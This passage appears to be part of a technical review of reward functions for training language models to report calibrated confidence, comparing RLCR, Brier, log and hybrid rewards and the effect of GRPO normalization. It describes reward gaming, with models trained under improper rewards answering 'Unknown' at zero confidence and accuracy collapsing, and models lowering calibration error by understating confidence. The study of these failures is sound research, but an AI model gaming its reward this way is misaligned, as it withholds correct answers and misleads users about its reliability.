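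RLCR passes because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier term makes the reward fail, because a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one earns 0. The plain log term also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. A correctness-only reward passes only in a weak sense, because f and g are constant and the model gains nothing by reporting its confidence honestly.

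#### The link to penalties for errors

The same conditions follow from the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which subtract t/(1 − t) from the score for an error when the confidence threshold is t. Suppose each threshold t has a weight w(t), and the model answers at every threshold below its stated confidence c. A right answer then adds the integral of w(t) from 0 to c to the score, and a wrong answer subtracts the integral of w(t) × t/(1 − t) over the same range.

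With w(t) = 2(1 − t), a right answer gets 2c − c² and a wrong one gets −c², which is the RLCR reward. With equal weights, a right answer gets c and a wrong one gets c + ln(1 − c), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. They prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted sum of this kind plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers, with the first at least as large as the second. Choosing such a reward therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold. A correctness-only reward gives every threshold zero weight and adds a constant 1 for right answers.

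#### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards on several datasets. The table shows accuracy on a modified HotpotQA, in which they removed two of the supplied paragraphs at random, and on the hard questions from two mathematics datasets.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | Big-Math, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
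| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Plain log term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Log term × 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 42.6% | 31.4% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 29.2% | 31.7% |

On HotpotQA, the results follow the theory closely. The doubled Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, and the plain log term cut it further at every difficulty level. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only the confidence and gave no reward for correct answers, accuracy was below 0.1% on every dataset. They warn that engineers may overlook this behavior if it affects only some questions, because overall accuracy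 can still rise.

The theory was less accurate for mathematics. On the hard Big-Math questions, the 32% chance of a correct answer is below both cut-offs, but the doubled Brier term barely lowered accuracy and the plain log term lowered it only moderately. On DeepMath, both rewards brought accuracy to nearly zero even on easy questions, which the correctness-only model got right 53% of the time. For many of those, an honest attempt should have earned more reward under the doubled Brier term. The conditions determine which behavior earns the most reward, but not whether training will produce it. Big-Math's easier questions, with accuracies of 95% and 75%, may have kept the model attempting answers.

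The log term was harmless when Tan and colleagues multiplied it by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. An honest attempt then earns more than a deliberately wrong answer unless the attempt's chance of success is below roughly 1.3%. They also suggest restricting stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203, but did not test this. At the lower limit, right and wrong answers would earn the same reward, which satisfies the remaining condition.

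The Brier-log hybrid satisfies all the conditions, but training with it gave accuracy 12.7 percentage points lower on hard DeepMath questions than training with the correctness-only reward. Training with a reward that can't be gamed may still give poor results for other reasons.

### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

Several rewards can have the same optimum but punish deviations from it differently. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by stating 90% or 50% instead, for the rewards that Tan and colleagues arrange in order. (The numbers in the names are settings of two families of rewards that they constructed.)

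| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

RLCR penalizes overstated and understated confidence equally. The hybrid penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points nearly three times as much as understating it by the same amount. This makes no difference to a model that reports the exact probability, but real models make errors, and the shape of the penalty influences whether they overstate or understate their confidence.

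Across three small models and four datasets, average confidence relative to accuracy was generally lower for rewards further down the table. Correctness-only training left the models most overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. A developer who considers false certainty worse than excessive caution could choose a reward near the bottom of the table, though the DeepMath result is a reason to check accuracy as well.

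### Training only the confidence

A model can't raise its reward by changing its answer if training holds the answer fixed. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first, then treated that answer as part of the prompt and trained only the confidence that followed. This let them use a log score without a separate reward for correct answers. The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. For scoring, they kept confidence slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

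They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Its ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Training could have changed accuracy, because the same weights produce both the answers and the confidence, but accuracy also stayed roughly the same in four other models. Calibration improved less in some of these, and the two Qwen2.5 models still had an ECE of 0.13 to 0.15 after training.

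Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, reached a similar goal without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, their training program reads the probability it assigns to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. If π(i) is the probability of writing "i%", the loss is

Σ π(i) × (y − i/100)²,

which is the average Brier score of the number the model would write. Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward estimates the same average by sampling numbers one at a time, whereas this loss uses all 101 at once.

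Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.667, the model should always write "67%". This happens because the loss is linear in the probabilities π(i), which is the same reason a correctness-only reward favors a single answer. Putting all the probability on one token is harmless here because the percentage the model writes indicates its uncertainty.

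Training on HotpotQA with this loss gave very different results in three models:

| Model | HotpotQA ECE, before | HotpotQA ECE, after | Average over five sets, before | Average over five sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.439 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.287 |

Qwen2.5 remained badly calibrated even on the type of question it was trained on. The expected value of a proper loss is lowest when stated confidence matches the probability of being correct, but training can end far from that optimum.

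### Adding confidence in the reasoning

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) start from the RLCR reward and also ask the model how confident it is that its reasoning is sound. If the answer is right, they subtract a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the model's confidence in its answer and its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is proportional to the square of its confidence in its reasoning.

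They trained two models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of other questions:

| Training | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Correctness-only | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

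RL-ARC did modestly better than RLCR on accuracy and ECE. On mathematics, it reached 56.5% accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 54.8% for RLCR, and an AUROC of 0.83 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.76 for RLCR.

With both penalties, the reward is no longer proper. If each has a weight of 1 and an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating about 58% confidence in the answer and about 40% in the reasoning. Pressure toward underconfidence can lower the ECE of models that tend to be overconfident on new tasks. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.15 on the new tasks when Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, which makes 70% the best confidence to state in this example.

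### Rewarding the answer probability itself

All the rewards above score a number that the model writes. A reward can also act on the probability with which the model chooses its answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), which concerns small models that choose from a list of options, gives a short proof that one such reward reproduces training on the Brier score.

Let p(a) be the probability of option a, and let c(a) be 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The reward for choosing a is c(a) − p(a). In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each choice moves the weights along the gradient of ln p(a), multiplied by the reward. Since p(a) times the gradient ∇ of ln p(a) equals the gradient of p(a), the average update is

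Σ p(a) × [c(a) − p(a)] × ∇ln p(a) = Σ [c(a) − p(a)] × ∇p(a) = −½ ∇ Σ [p(a) − c(a)]².

The last expression is half the step that would lower the Brier score most steeply. (The calculation treats the reward as a fixed number, as training programs do.)

Suppose three options have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being right, but the model chooses them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average rewards are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so training shifts probability away from the first option. Once the model's probabilities match the true chances, every option has an average reward of zero and training stops shifting the probabilities. A correctness-only reward would keep raising the first option's probability.

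*SanSi* (2026) tested this reward on another model that chooses among options. When training subtracts the average reward of G sampled choices, the identity still holds except for a factor of (G − 1)/G. In three pairs of runs, the average ECE was 0.076 with this reward and 0.093 with supervised training, and accuracy was about the same.

Antunes and colleagues nevertheless advise against reinforcement learning when the right option is known, because minimizing the Brier score directly has the same optimum without the noise from sampling. They recommend reinforcement learning only when the result of the chosen action is all that becomes known. For example, an office that sends a court document to one department finds out whether that department was right, but not which other one would have been. They train their own model on the sum of log loss and squared error, using the squared error to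 limit the influence of mislabeled examples.

The identity is harder to apply to a model that reasons before it answers, because such a model can reach the same answer through many different chains of reasoning. The training program therefore can't compute p(a) from a single response and would have to estimate it by sampling.

### How normalization can defeat a proper reward

The training algorithm can cause overconfidence even if the reward is proper. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that GRPO can make a model extremely overconfident because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Their reward was the log score of the probability the model stated for a yes-or-no event, so their result does not explain the overconfidence that correctness-only rewards produce.

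Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the stated probabilities in a group of three attempts are 60%, 70% and 80%. The table shows the average score GRPO assigns to each attempt, with and without the division.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens, divided | Score if it does not, divided | Average, divided | Average, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.25 | 1.15 | −0.53 | −0.005 |
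| 70% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.017 |
| 80% | 1.19 | −1.29 | 0.45 | −0.012 |

The forecast with the best average score is 70% without the division and 80% with it. When the event does not happen, the three log scores are far apart because 80% is a much worse forecast than 60%, and the division shrinks this large penalty. Each outcome then has about the same effect on the model's forecast when it occurs, so the more common outcome determines which way the forecast moves. The imbalance grows as the model moves toward higher probabilities.

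Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a minimal model that chose a probability from 1% to 99% for each of 20 kinds of event. With the division, the model learned to choose 1% for every event less likely than not and 99% for every event more likely than not. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. In both versions, the outcome the model rated more likely occurred 75% of the time, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

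They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. With division by the standard deviation, the ECE was 0.292 and the AUROC was 0.69. Without it, the ECE fell to 0.036 and the AUROC rose to 0.72. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms that omit this division also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

Bereket and Leskovec calculated the same kind of bias for the Brier score but did not train a model with it. In the example above, a Brier reward would give the 80% forecast an average score of 0.43, almost the same as the log score does. Damani and colleagues, who trained with RLCR, and Tan and colleagues both left the division out of GRPO. An engineer who adds a Brier term to an ordinary GRPO program may therefore get worse calibration than these two groups did.

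### Is a calibrated model honest?

A model's honesty depends on what it has grounds to believe as well as on what turns out to be true, and none of these rewards can measure those grounds. A model that answers −1 at zero confidence is perfectly calibrated but withholds its best guess. Whether that is a fault depends on the application. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should decline to answer or speculate and state a confidence near zero.

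Discrimination on new tasks is a better test than ECE, because a model can lower its ECE by stating lower confidence overall. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have done this in Lee and Lee's experiments. RLCR cut its ECE on new tasks from 0.49 to 0.20, but its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.54, so it still had almost no ability to tell which of its answers were likely to be wrong. Its Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than it would have got by stating each test set's average accuracy for every question (at most 0.25).

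Other results are more encouraging. Training with RLCR on HotpotQA raised AUROC on new tasks from 0.54 to 0.68. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested their TriviaQA model on medical exam questions, where AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 and ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29. Li and colleagues trained their models to state percentages, then asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead. These words also separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of competing methods, so the models had learned more than to write certain numbers.

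Good discrimination could still come from outward signs of difficulty, such as an obscure topic or a missing paragraph. A model that Damani and colleagues trained to judge another model's answers had an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA, close to RLCR's 0.69. A model could learn to judge its own answers as an outside reader would. On new tasks, however, the outside judges reached only 0.58 to 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own answers can use the internal features that produced them, but they did not test this explanation.

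#### Stated confidence and answer probability

If stated confidence reflected the same information as answer probability, the two should separate right from wrong answers about equally well. The table compares their AUROC. The answer probabilities come from the correctness-only model in the rows for Damani and for Lee and Lee, and from the model before training in the last row.

| Study and model | Questions | Answer probability | Stated confidence after training |
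|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR | HotpotQA | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR | mathematics | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR | mathematics | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B with RLCR | mathematics | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Bani-Harouni, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.86 |

In three of the five rows the values are close, and in the other two stated confidence does clearly better. On TriviaQA, the untrained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59, while its answer probability reached 0.78. The model therefore had information about its own reliability that its stated confidence did not reflect, and training made stated confidence reflect at least that much. But equal AUROCs do not show that the two measures agree on individual questions.

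A model's answer probability and stated confidence need not agree. Under RLCR, the best policy for the three uncertain answers was to give the first one every time and state a confidence of 50%. The model's answer probability would then be 100%, but its stated confidence would be the accurate estimate of its chance of being right. After this kind of training, answer probability shows how firmly the model has settled on an answer, so it is no longer a good standard for checking stated confidence.

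Damani and colleagues used another check that does not depend on answer probability. They sampled several responses to each question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. For the RLCR model, the total was close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions it was often above 100%, though lower than for the correctness-only model, which means the RLCR model's stated confidence was too high for at least one answer. A total near 100% is weaker evidence of consistent beliefs, since a model that always states 50% would also total 100% whenever it gives two different answers.
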